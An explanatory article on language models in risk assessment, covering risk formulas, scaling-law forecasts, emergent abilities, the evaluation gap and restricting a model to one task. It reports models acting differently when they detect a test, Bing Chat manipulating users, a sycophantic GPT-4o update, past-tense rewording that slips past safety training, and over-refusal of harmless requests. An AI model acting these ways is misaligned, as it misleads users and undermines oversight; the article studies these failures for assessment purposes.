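# Language models in risk assessment: why their behaviour is hard to predict, and how task-specific tests compensate

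## Risk assessment pipelines and the places of a language model in them

A risk assessment is an organised attempt to work out what could go wrong in a system or situation, how likely that is and how bad it would be, so that somebody can decide what to do about it. Airlines, banks, carmakers and hospitals carry them out. In recent years, some assessors have begun to hand parts of this work to large language models (LLMs), the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM can list hazards, grade their severity, estimate probabilities or check what another program has written. Developers and regulators also assess the risks of the models themselves.

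Most sizeable assessments run as a risk assessment pipeline, a fixed sequence of steps in which each works on the result of the one before. Each step is called a component. A committee with a form, a lookup table or a language model can carry out a step. When a language model does so, the component consists of the model, its prompt (the instructions and material it receives), its settings and the format of its output.

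### The stages, from scope to monitoring

Industries name the steps of a risk assessment pipeline differently but follow them in nearly the same order. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the international standard, starts with scope and criteria, then covers identifying, analysing and evaluating risks, and ends with treatment, monitoring and review. A hospital ward that uses infusion pumps, which feed a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, can illustrate each step.

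The assessors first define the scope: which pumps, wards and patients to cover, and how much harm counts as too much. Then they look for hazards, meaning anything that could cause harm, such as a mistyped rate, a flat battery or two drugs with similar names. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, tells employers in *Steps needed to manage risk* to search their accident records, talk to their staff and think of non-routine work such as maintenance and cleaning.

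No list of hazards is complete. Critics distrusted an early study of nuclear reactor safety because it could not include accidents nobody had thought of. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) replied that a list of hazards for any alternative to a reactor would also be incomplete. They proposed adding an "other" category to the list and asking what probability to assign it.

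For each hazard, the assessors rate how severe the harm would be and estimate how likely it is, using either numbers or grades such as "minor" and "major". They then compare the result with the threshold from the first step. Aviation has an unusually precise threshold. In the United States, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite this as an example for AI to follow. By contrast, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that the published safety frameworks of the companies that build the most capable AI models typically contain no explicit numerical limit on risk.

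After the comparison, the ward decides whether to accept the risk, reduce it (for example, by using a pump that rejects implausible rates) or stop using the pump. It then monitors the risk, because the assessment goes out of date. HSE tells employers to review their controls when staff, processes or equipment change, and to consider a review after a near miss.

The word "evaluation" causes confusion between risk managers, who use it for comparing a risk with a threshold, and AI researchers, who use it for any test of a model.

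### Risk as a quantity

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish hazard from risk, two words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Their example is the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it. The risk is great in a rowboat but small on a large liner, because the same ocean is less likely to harm someone on the liner.

Murray and colleagues break risk down into three factors:

risk = frequency of triggering events × probability that a triggering event leads to harm × size of the harm

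Suppose, with invented numbers, that nurses on the ward mistype a pump's rate 200 times a year. One error in fifty gets past every check and harms a patient, and each harmed patient spends five extra days in hospital. The risk is 200 × 0.02 × 5, or 20 extra hospital days a year. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, from an engineering textbook, notes that the unit depends on how one measures the harm, and that many engineers use money and so get euros per year.

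Separating the three factors is useful because different measures act on different ones. A clearer keypad lowers the frequency of slips. A second nurse who checks the rate lowers the probability that a slip reaches the patient, and an antidote on the ward limits the harm.

The single number at the end can mislead, however. Imagine a software fault that strikes once in fifty years and then costs 1,000 extra days. Its product is also 20 days a year, yet no hospital would prepare for it in the same way as for a steady trickle of typing errors. Kaplan and Garrick objected to "probability times consequence" for this reason. They define risk as the whole list of scenarios, each with its probability and its consequence:

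R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. Without the probabilities, this is only a list of hazards and their severities. The European Commission's *Article 3* text of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity but gives no rule for combining them, so it is closer to this list of scenarios, probabilities and damage than to a simple product. The product is still useful for ranking many similar hazards, and numerical risk models build on it, usually with ranges instead of single values.

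### How a language model produces text

An LLM is a neural network with a very large set of numerical weights, which an automatic training process has adjusted. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, and repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

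A language model usually chooses each token partly by chance, so the same input can give different outputs. Suppose a model grading the severity of an incident gives "3" a probability of 70% and "2" a probability of 28%. Ten runs on the same incident report will yield about seven 3s and three 2s, and each grade will look equally definite. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice. Near zero, the model almost always chooses the most probable token. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set it to 0.1 in *SAFARI*, a test of LLMs on car safety, to reduce this variation, though some of their models did not offer the setting. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) instead describes a model by the distribution of its answers, from which a tester can estimate how often an undesirable answer will occur.

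One language model can do many jobs because its training is so general. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of text, including summaries, translations, exam answers and accident reports, and then refine it with examples and feedback. A user picks a job by describing it in the prompt. An older kind of text classifier needed labelled examples for each new job and could do only the jobs it was trained for. However, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that researchers cannot easily predict which tasks such a broadly trained model will be able to do, especially as developers train models at ever greater scales.

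The prompt is part of the component because changing it can alter the results as much as changing the model would. Wu and colleagues gave nine LLMs driving situations in which a car accelerates unintentionally, and asked for the risk class under the car industry's safety standard. They tested the same models, with identical weights, on two prompts. One contained three worked examples, and the other contained the same examples but also asked the model to write out its reasoning first. With the first prompt, the models wrongly put 14.9% of the hazards that needed special safety measures into the class that needs none, compared with 41.0% with the second.

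### Two roles

People can assess the risks of a language model itself, as they might those of a bridge or a drug. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, commit to roughly the stages above. If their models are among those with "systemic" risks, they identify and analyse those risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and take measures where they are not. They do this before a release or a major update, and according to CSET they must repeat it until every identified risk is acceptable.

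The model can also do some of the assessing. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) had five LLMs rate the risk in 18 cybersecurity scenarios. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025), a model wrote an entire risk assessment document for forestry machines. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, 2026) automated the assessment of AI itself. Its pipeline takes a description of an intended use and returns a card of the relevant risks, with evidence for each from the research literature.

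A language model that carries out part of a risk assessment (the second role) has to be assessed itself (the first role). Otherwise, its errors pass undetected into every later step. In the cybersecurity study, the five models rated risks on average 1.66 points lower than human experts did, on a scale from 0 to 10. That gap alone does not prove the models wrong, since the experts' ratings are judgements too. But in a pipeline that escalates only risks rated 7 or higher, a shift of that size would lower a scenario from the experts' 8 to 6.34, and nobody would look at it again. In the forestry study, six of the twelve safety and security experts interviewed said they would not trust the generated document because it contained inaccuracies and inconsistencies and left information out.

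A model can also do well on a task overall and still fail at an important part of it. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 LLMs on deciding whether a hospital must report an incident to the state, which hospital experts in Minnesota now do largely by hand. In some of the test cases the rules are ambiguous, and the right answer is to pass the case to a person. GPT-5 reached the correct verdict in 90.2% of all cases, but its F1 score for recognising the ambiguous ones was only 12.8 out of 100. F1 combines the share of ambiguous cases that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Because only about 5% of the test cases were ambiguous, this failure had little effect on overall accuracy, but a hospital that relied on the model to hand over doubtful cases would need to know the F1 score.

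AI researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed, shared sets of test items. CSET notes that general benchmarks track the field's progress and do not measure a model's fitness for any one task. An organisation that wants to measure fitness needs a task-specific evaluation, which tests the model on the inputs, outputs and errors that matter for one defined use. *PSEBench* is close to such an evaluation for its Minnesota task, although a particular hospital's reports may differ from those it contains.

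The test may itself use a language model, which then needs testing too. Wu and colleagues used an LLM judge to grade the other models' hazard descriptions, and compared its grades with those of certified safety engineers on a sample of 180 outputs. Han and colleagues used LLMs to write and check their 5,074 cases. Two patient safety experts then reviewed 90 of the cases and agreed with the intended answer in 87. Murray and colleagues likewise accept LLMs as probability estimators only after comparing them with human experts. In each pipeline, human experts make the final check on a small sample.

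### An invented example: incident reports in a hospital group

In this invented example, a hospital group's staff file 20,000 incident reports a year, about 55 a day. An LLM reads each report, writes a short summary, names the hazard and assigns one of four severity grades. About 2% of reports deserve the top grade, which triggers an investigation within 24 hours.

In a typical report, a nurse might describe finding a pump that had been running at ten times the prescribed rate for twenty minutes. The patient had become drowsy but recovered. The model then produces a two-sentence summary, the hazard "wrong infusion rate", and a grade.

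The scale of the example is realistic. *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* used 75,000 incident reports from one Swedish region, filed between 2019 and 2024. The model decided whether a report concerned a medication error, and on a sample of 200 it agreed with two pharmacists in 96% of cases. Its accuracy was 76.5% when it also had to name the subcategory. The invented group's task is closer to this harder one. Incidents are also common. *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation* puts the share of hospital stays in Canada that involve unintended harm at about 6%.

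The model handles two stages of this pipeline, identifying hazards and rating their severity. Managers set the scope and the threshold in advance, and the decision follows directly from comparing the model's severity rating with the threshold. The safety team, not the model, estimates likelihood later by counting how often each hazard appears in the reports, so giving the same hazard three different names would distort the count.

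The risk equation applies to the language model as well as to the pumps. About 400 reports a year deserve the top grade. If the model gives one in ten of them a lower grade, 40 serious incidents a year are not investigated within 24 hours. The harm depends on whether anyone else catches the mistake and on what happens on the ward in the meantime, perhaps a second patient being put on the same faulty pump. Errors in the other direction do less harm individually, but many more reports are open to them. If the model wrongly gives the top grade to just 1% of the remaining 19,600 reports, it sends investigators to 196 incidents that did not need them, more than one for every two genuine ones they investigate. A model that never gave the top grade would still be right about whether to give it in 98% of reports.

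## Why a language model's behaviour is hard to predict, even for its developer

According to Bengio and colleagues, developers do not always foresee which behaviours will emerge when they train a new language model, and they cannot give robust numerical assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. A pump maker, by contrast, can state how accurately a pump delivers a drug. The managers of the invented hospital group will want to know how a model will behave before they let it grade 20,000 incident reports a year, but its developer cannot give them a similar assurance.

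Some things about a model are much easier to predict than others, though, and people who discuss the subject often run four questions together:

- What will the next model be able to do? The hospital group might ask this if it is thinking of waiting for a better version.
- How will a given model answer a given input, such as the report of a pump running at ten times the prescribed rate?
- How will the model's behaviour change with the context, for example if a manager asks it for a briefing on the same incident instead of a grade?
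- How often will the model fail in use? For the hospital group, this includes how many of the 400 most serious reports a year it will grade too low.

Developers have a strong financial reason to try to predict how their next model will behave, because building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Average performance follows a formula

A developer training a model tracks its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of a text. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is 0 for a probability of 100%, 0.69 for 50% and 4.6 for 1%. The developer averages the loss over a large, varied sample of text.

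Average loss falls in a regular way as developers put more into training. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law, and Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, give its typical form:

L(C) = αC^(−β)

Here C is an input to training, such as compute (the number of calculations), and L is the reducible loss, the part that better training can remove. Some loss always remains, because nobody can predict every next word. Researchers find the constants α and β by fitting the curve to the losses of models they have already trained. If β were 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply L by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A developer can therefore train a series of small models, fit the curve to their losses and extend it to estimate the loss of a large model before training it.

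OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance using small models that took about 0.1% of the resources the final model needed, according to Bowman (2023) in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*. Researchers have since refined the method. *Skaling* (2026) predicted the loss of 112 high-compute training runs from lower-compute ones with an average error of 0.6%, about a quarter of an older formula's error on the same runs. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a model trained with eight times the compute of any run used to fit the curve performed slightly better than the curve predicted.

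Scaling laws are patterns in past results, and nothing guarantees that they will continue. Bengio and colleagues note that these laws have held while models grew about a million times larger, but may break down beyond the range tested so far.

### Why a smooth average hides particular skills

Average loss is a poor guide to whether a model can grade an incident report. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the developer Anthropic, made this point early. It compared the problem to weather forecasting, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a particular day. One of its examples was three-digit addition by different sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the network's adjustable weights) got less than 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion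 got 8% right, and the version with 175 billion got 80% right.

A skill can improve this suddenly without visibly changing the average loss because it accounts for so little of the text. Suppose the answers to three-digit sums make up one token in a million of the developer's sample. If a model learns to answer them perfectly, and its loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0, the average loss falls by only 0.000005, which is too little to notice on a loss curve.

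Bowman compared training a larger model to buying a mystery box, because the developer can count on valuable new abilities but does not know which ones. On BIG-Bench, a benchmark with more than 200 tasks, larger models tended to do better overall, but their scores on individual tasks could rise gradually, jump, stay flat, fall or fluctuate. In a competition in the summer of 2021, with cash prizes and access to experts, professional forecasters predicted the best scores on two tasks for each of the next four years. A year later, models had already passed the forecast for 2024.

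### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei and colleagues named these jumps in 2022, calling an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and it appears suddenly once size or compute crosses some threshold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that score no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. The dispute is about this sudden kind of emergence. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers also apply the word to any ability that nobody explicitly trained into a model, such as legal reasoning, whether or not it appeared suddenly.

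In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness might come from the scoring. Many benchmarks mark an answer right or wrong, with no partial credit. If a task has ten steps and one mistake spoils the result, a model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
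| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a model's success rate on each step of a task rises from 50% to 80%, its score on the whole task rises from almost nothing to only 11%. A smaller improvement in each step, from 80% to 99%, then raises the whole-task score to 90%. This progress would look like a sudden new ability to someone who scored only whole tasks, but steady to someone who scored each step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a general formula. If Z is a model's underlying score and a test records only whether Z exceeds a pass mark τ, the test measures A = P(Z > τ), which can rise sharply while Z rises smoothly.

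This explains many of the published jumps, but the jumps still matter because people often need the whole task done correctly. A medication list with nine correct doses and one wrong one is dangerous, so the rise from 11% to 90% makes a real difference to a ward that relies on the list, whatever caused it. Scoring the individual steps can help predict the rise, but only for tasks that somebody has already thought of and broken into steps.

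Some abilities appear suddenly even when they are measured on a continuous scale with no pass mark. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size that started from different random weights. They tracked the probability that each model gave to the correct next token in simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated series of numbers. This probability stayed very small until some point in training, then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next. The jump came at a different point in each run. Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the series, although all ten did at both 160 and 410 million parameters.

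The researchers traced the leaps to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. When they copied attention patterns from the version just after a leap into the version just before it, most of the ability appeared immediately. The leaps occurred during training, in models that are tiny by current standards, so they do not establish what happens as models get larger. But they show that two models of the same design and size can end up with different skills because of a random draw at the start of training.

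A sudden leap in ability can sometimes be forecast. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 very small models and watched for an internal change that precedes one well-understood skill, copying earlier patterns. The change typically appeared 975 training steps before the skill, or about 15% of the run. Howe then built an artificial language in which the same change was useful for another reason. There, the change led to false alarms for all ten models that could not learn the skill, and only a rule that combined it with a second signal avoided the error. Forecasting a skill this way requires knowing the mechanism behind it, and researchers don't know of such a mechanism for a skill as complex as grading incident reports.

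### Forecasting task scores in 2025 and 2026

Developers want to forecast task scores as reliably as they forecast loss, but recent studies disagree on how close they are to doing so. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that on 18 of them (39%), scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores variously fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, followed no trend or were very noisy.

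Details of the set-up also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, the scores of one group's models followed a clean trend, while those of another group's models went up and down. The two groups had trained their models on some of the same text, but their experiments differed in, for example, the number of answer choices.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more hopeful result at Apple. They ran 130 training experiments and left loss out of the forecast, relating a benchmark's accuracy Q directly to the training compute C:

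−log Q = A/C^α

Krajewski and colleagues fitted A and α separately for each benchmark. For example, suppose a model scores 40%, so −log Q is 0.92, and α is 0.2. Ten times the compute reduces −log Q to 0.58, which is a score of 56%, and a hundred times the compute raises the score to 69%. They fitted the formula to their smaller runs and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The error averaged 2 percentage points across twelve benchmarks, ranging from half a point on a set of science exam questions to 5.6 points on school mathematics problems.

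Hu and colleagues trained a separate neural network to forecast a model's scores instead of using a formula. From the first 20% of a training run, the network predicted the model's later scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula. The formula's error was about four times as large on unfamiliar kinds of model as on models like those used to fit it.

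These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Krajewski and colleagues used one model design and, for their main result, a fixed ratio of training text to parameters, while Lourie and colleagues compared studies that differed in many such details. A developer that keeps these details fixed can forecast a model's average score on a familiar benchmark fairly well, at least for a model several times larger than those it has already trained.

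Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored within 5 points of random guessing because those scores were too noisy, so their formula cannot predict a skill that none of the smaller models has begun to show. Bengio and colleagues also report that recent improvements have come increasingly from further training after the main training run and from extra computation while a model answers. Forecasts based on the main run mostly leave out these improvements.

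Accuracy is an average, so even a perfect forecast of it would not show which kinds of cases a model gets wrong. Correctly predicting GPT-5's overall score on the Minnesota hospital cases would not have revealed that the model had trouble with the ambiguous ones.

### An open list of errors

An organisation that uses a finished model can give it any input and read the answer, so it does not have to forecast anything about training. But it cannot try every input, and it has no short description of the inputs it has not tried.

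A spam filter's behaviour is much easier to predict than a language model's. The filter may receive any email, but it only classifies each one as spam or genuine, so it can make only two kinds of error: letting spam through or blocking a genuine message. Its owner can count both kinds on a few thousand labelled emails and estimate next month's error rates fairly well, unless spammers change their methods.

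A general-purpose language model can take in any text and return any text, and what counts as an error depends on who is using it and for what. A summary of an incident might leave out that the patient recovered, invent a second dose or name a nurse who should have stayed anonymous. Leaving out the recovery hardly matters to an engineer looking for faulty pumps, but it matters a lot if a relative will read the summary. No one can list all the errors such a model might make, because its users and uses aren't all known.

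Ganguli and colleagues add that an ability can remain unknown until someone happens to try an input that reveals it. Their example is *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy role-play game that ran on a version of GPT-3 adapted for that purpose. Players discovered that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic, so a product built for one purpose had GPT-3's full range of abilities. Useful abilities can also go unnoticed. According to Bowman, researchers found out only several months after GPT-3's public release that it did better on hard problems if the user asked it to write out its reasoning.

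Success on one input also doesn't guarantee success on a similar one. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which adding irrelevant information to mathematics problems made models markedly less accurate, and another in which rewording a harmful request in the past tense got it past a model's safety training. In a third, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopia. A person who does well on a few examples of a task can usually do the next one, but an assessor who assumes the same of a language model will trust it too soon.

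Developers cannot reliably predict a language model's behaviour by inspecting the model itself. It has billions or even trillions of parameters, and what it has learned is spread across many of them. As a result, Bengio and colleagues write, researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to a particular output.

The hospital group can reduce the number of possible errors by narrowing what it asks for. With four severity grades, the model can make twelve different errors, because it can mistake each grade for any of the other three. The safety team can count all twelve, but it can't list every possible error in the free-text summary that the model writes alongside the grade.

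### The same facts in a different context

A model responds to everything in its prompt, including why the user wants an answer. Risk assessors depend on models not to infer causation from correlation alone. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested how responding to the prompt in this way affects that caution.

Okumura wrote six business scenarios in which the evidence was too weak to establish a cause. In one, a firm's staff spent 40% less time writing reports after the firm adopted AI, but other workflow improvements could have explained the change. Four models (GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) received every scenario ten times in each of two framings, for 480 trials in total. One framing asked for an academic examination of the data, and the other asked for advice a manager could use at a meeting. Okumura counted an answer as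 cautious if it identified a specific problem with the causal claim, such as another possible cause or the lack of a comparison group.

Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of answers were cautious in the academic framing, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% in the practical framing. Of the 35 cautious answers in the practical framing, 34 came from a single scenario, in which the user asked how the firm should judge the matter. In the other five scenarios, the user took some course of action for granted, and only 1 of the 200 answers was cautious.

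Okumura then ran the practical trials again and, after each answer, asked the model in one sentence to reconsider from a causal perspective. The share of cautious answers rose to between 73.3% and 100%. The models could find the flaw in the evidence, but they rarely included it in their answers to requests for advice.

The wording of the prompts probably accounts for part of the gap. The academic prompt included an instruction to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships", which nearly gives away the answer, while the practical prompt contained no such hint. Testing an academic prompt without those words would show how much the setting alone matters. The experiment also used only six scenarios, all about AI in organisations. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the tested models, graded all the answers. Okumura checked 50 of its grades and agreed with 90% of them, but all 50 were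 for that model's own answers in the practical framing.

Grading errors on that scale could not produce a drop of more than 80 percentage points in every model. Users who want advice seldom supply such a hint. Suppose the hospital group tests its model with exam questions about cause and effect, and the model passes. A manager then pastes in figures that show fewer pump incidents since a training course, and asks for a paragraph to persuade the board to extend the course. The exam result is a poor guide to whether that paragraph will mention that the hospital also bought new pumps that year.

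### The gap between tests and use

How often a model fails in use depends on which inputs it receives, in what proportions and in what context. The proportions alone can make a large difference. Suppose a model misgrades 2% of reports written in full sentences and 10% of those written in abbreviations. If 5% of the reports in a test are abbreviated, the model will misgrade 2.4% of the test reports. In an emergency department where 40% are abbreviated, it will misgrade 5.2%.

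Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. They used evidence published before December 2025, so newer models have surpassed those they discuss, but the causes they describe are not specific to those models. The benchmark's questions may have been in a model's training data, or a multiple-choice format may let it reach the right answer by a shortcut. Real work often involves missing information and limited resources, which test tasks tend to leave out. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and may behave differently during a test.

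In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing users' false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. They scored about the same as more reliable models on standard benchmarks, so a buyer who compared only those scores would have had no reason to prefer the safer version.

Developers have been surprised in the same way. Bowman notes that Microsoft tested Bing Chat extensively before launching it in 2023, yet early versions still behaved in bizarre and manipulative ways towards users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, so that it flattered people and endorsed their doubtful ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a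 small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead with the release. None of the tests it used to make that decision measured sycophancy.

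## Defining the task and its limits

A company that releases a chatbot to the public has to test it for every use people might make of it, and it will miss some. An organisation that wants a model for only one job can decide in advance what the model will do, then make it hard to use for anything else. It records this decision in a use statement, which describes what the model will do, for whom, on what inputs, and what happens as a result of its output.

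Makers of medical software in Britain already write something similar, which the MHRA, the medicines and medical devices regulator, calls the intended purpose. In *Crafting an intended purpose* (2023), the MHRA asks manufacturers to describe what the software does, which patients it covers, who uses it and in what environment, and to document foreseeable misuse. A description of a language model needs a few more entries, because the model accepts almost any text and can take actions if connected to other software.

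### A use statement for the hospital group

The invented hospital group's statement might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Grade the severity of incident reports and name the hazard, so that the safety team sees the worst incidents first |
| Users and people affected | Users: trained members of the safety team. Affected: patients, and staff who file reports or appear in them |
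| Permitted inputs | One report at a time, in English, from an adult ward, with names removed |
| Output format | One of four grades or "refer to a person"; one of 40 hazard labels or "other"; a quotation that supports the grade; a two-sentence summary |
| Tools | None |
| Decision that follows | The top grade opens an investigation within 24 hours. A person reads referred reports the same day. Other reports wait for a weekly review |
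| Foreseeable misuse | Ranking wards or staff by their grades; asking for treatment advice; taking a low grade as proof that nobody was harmed |
| Do not use for | Deaths, which go straight to a person; children's and maternity wards; any version of the model or prompt that the group has not tested |

The statement of purpose has to be something a test could show to be false. "Grades the severity of incident reports" meets this requirement, because the group can compare the model's grades with those of experienced investigators, but "supports patient safety" is too vague to test. Adding a number makes the claim stricter. The MHRA's specimen statement for eye-scanning software specifies a sensitivity of at least 97% (the share of diseased eyes it flags) and a specificity of at least 88% (the share of healthy eyes it does not flag). If the hospital group required 95% sensitivity for the top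 grade, the model could miss at most 20 of the 400 most serious reports a year.

The task definition needs to list the people affected separately from the users, because mistakes in the grades that the safety team reads can harm patients. If a manufacturer does not say which patients its software covers, the MHRA assumes the largest possible group and expects evidence for all of them.

The permitted inputs should match that evidence. In one of the MHRA's illustrative cases, a manufacturer wants family doctors to use its software to detect gall bladder cancer in adults aged 18 to 70. Its test images all come from specialists at one leading hospital, and more than 80% of the patients are women. The manufacturer has to raise the minimum age to 45 and run a study with family doctors, which delays the product by two years. The hospital group likewise excludes children's wards until it has tested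 the model on their reports.

The harm an error does depends on the decision that follows from the grade. If the top grade only moved a report up a reading list, a missed incident would wait a few more days to be read, but here a miss could leave a faulty pump in use.

Misuse often starts with a reasonable request. A manager who ranks wards by average grade may end up punishing the wards that report most honestly. The MHRA warns of "function creep", in which developers keep adding features until the evidence no longer matches what the software does. An example would be adding a button that makes the model suggest the cause of an incident.

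### Closed labels, no tools and required quotations

A use statement restricts what people may do with the model, but the model will still answer a question about drug doses if somebody types one into a report. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the views of delegates who met in February 2026 to discuss medical products built on LLMs. They thought disclaimers gave too little protection and wanted manufacturers to build in technical limits. The hospital group has three such limits, and each has a drawback.

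With a closed set of labels, a program can reject any answer that is not on the list. Incidents that fit none of the specific labels go under "other", much as Kaplan and Garrick proposed for any list of hazards, and somebody has to read them. If 3% of reports end up there, that is 600 a year, or about 12 a week. Adding "refer to a person" to the four grades raises the number of ways to mistake one answer for another from 12 to 20, and the option helps only if the model uses it at the right times. GPT-5 did very badly at this on the ambiguous Minnesota cases.

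Without tools, the model cannot change a record or send a message, but it also cannot look anything up. Suppose a nurse reports that a patient received 400 mg of ibuprofen meant for someone else. Khosravi, Wen and colleagues point out in *MedGuardBench* (2026) that this dose is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for a patient who has impaired kidneys or takes the blood thinner warfarin. If the patient takes warfarin and the report does not mention it, the model has no basis for a correct grade. Letting the model search patient records would solve this but would also bring back much of the unpredictability that the group wanted to remove. A better compromise is for an ordinary program to attach the patient's current medicines and kidney function to each report, although this exposes more private data to the model.

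Requiring the model to quote its evidence lets a program check that the evidence appears in the report. The program would reject a quotation containing a dose the model had made up, but it would also reject a genuine quotation in which the model had corrected the nurse's spelling. The check doesn't show whether the quotation justifies the grade, and it doesn't help when a report is alarming because of what it omits, such as any sign that someone called a doctor.

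The summary is the hardest part to control because it is still free text. The group could drop it and show only quotations, but investigators would lose a quick overview. Restrictions can also drive people away. The workshop delegates worried that users who found a regulated product too limited would turn to a general chatbot without those limits.

### NVIDIA's risk classes

The chipmaker NVIDIA also develops AI models, and its risk scheme rewards this kind of restriction. The scheme's first screening, described in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), scores each model from 1 to 5 on three criteria. The highest score becomes the model's class. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

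| Class | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail, entertainment | Object detection, translation | Only responds to requests |
| 2 | Finance, education | Text generation, speech synthesis | Deterministic agent |
| 3 | Healthcare, transport | Molecule discovery | Non-deterministic agent |
| 4 | Defence and security | A wide variety of distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight |
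| 5 | (none) | A wide variety of undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval |

NVIDIA puts frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, in class 5 because they operate in an undefined domain and may have dangerous abilities. A description of the conditions in which a model will work helps testers choose their test cases, but no such description exists for a frontier model.

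Ordinary safeguards do not lower a model's class. A vision system for automated vehicles stays in class 3 even if it works perfectly. But a model can drop from class 5 to class 4 if the company tests it in a well-defined domain and then technically prevents its use outside the tested conditions. A business unit leader can approve a class 4 model, whereas a class 5 model needs approval from an independent committee. Under these rules, the hospital group's model would start in class 5 and could reach class 4 if its use were restricted in this way. It could never fall below class 3, because it works in healthcare.

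Simkin and colleagues concede that such a simple scheme has reliability problems, and they give no data on whether models in higher classes cause more harm. Still, the rule for moving down is sensible, because a restriction that exists only on paper does not lower a model's class. The rule is hard to apply to open models that anyone can download, such as Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA released in June 2026 and describes as "frontier-scale" (NVIDIA, 2026). A licence can forbid certain uses of such a model, but only the organisation that runs it can block them technically.

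### The case that safety belongs to the use

NVIDIA's scheme assumes that a model can be riskier in one use than in another. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, go further and argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying the context. Their example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, as many legitimate emails do. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. A model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

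Engineers have long thought about machines in this way. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) compare the same humanoid robot in two places. In a care home, it must limit its force when it touches frail residents. In a factory, the most important protection may be a way to disable its autonomy before maintenance staff start work. The car industry's safety standard does allow engineers to analyse a part without knowing which vehicle it is for. One of the three researchers advised on such an analysis of an electric motor, and they report that covering every possible arrangement of motors was harder than analysing one actual design. This kind of analysis would probably be harder still for a language model, which has far more possible uses than a motor.

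The argument is strongest when a correct and well-meant answer is dangerous only for some of the people who might receive it. Kim and colleagues call such an answer a "user-specific unsafe response" in *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025). One of their examples is a question about how much zolpidem, a sleeping pill, would be dangerous to take. The answer is useful to most people but could be deadly for someone who is suicidal. They gave 18 models, all now old, a description of the user along with each request. On average, the models refused only 18.6% of the requests that were dangerous for that user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 63.8%, but it also refused 30.5% of the requests that were harmless for the person asking.

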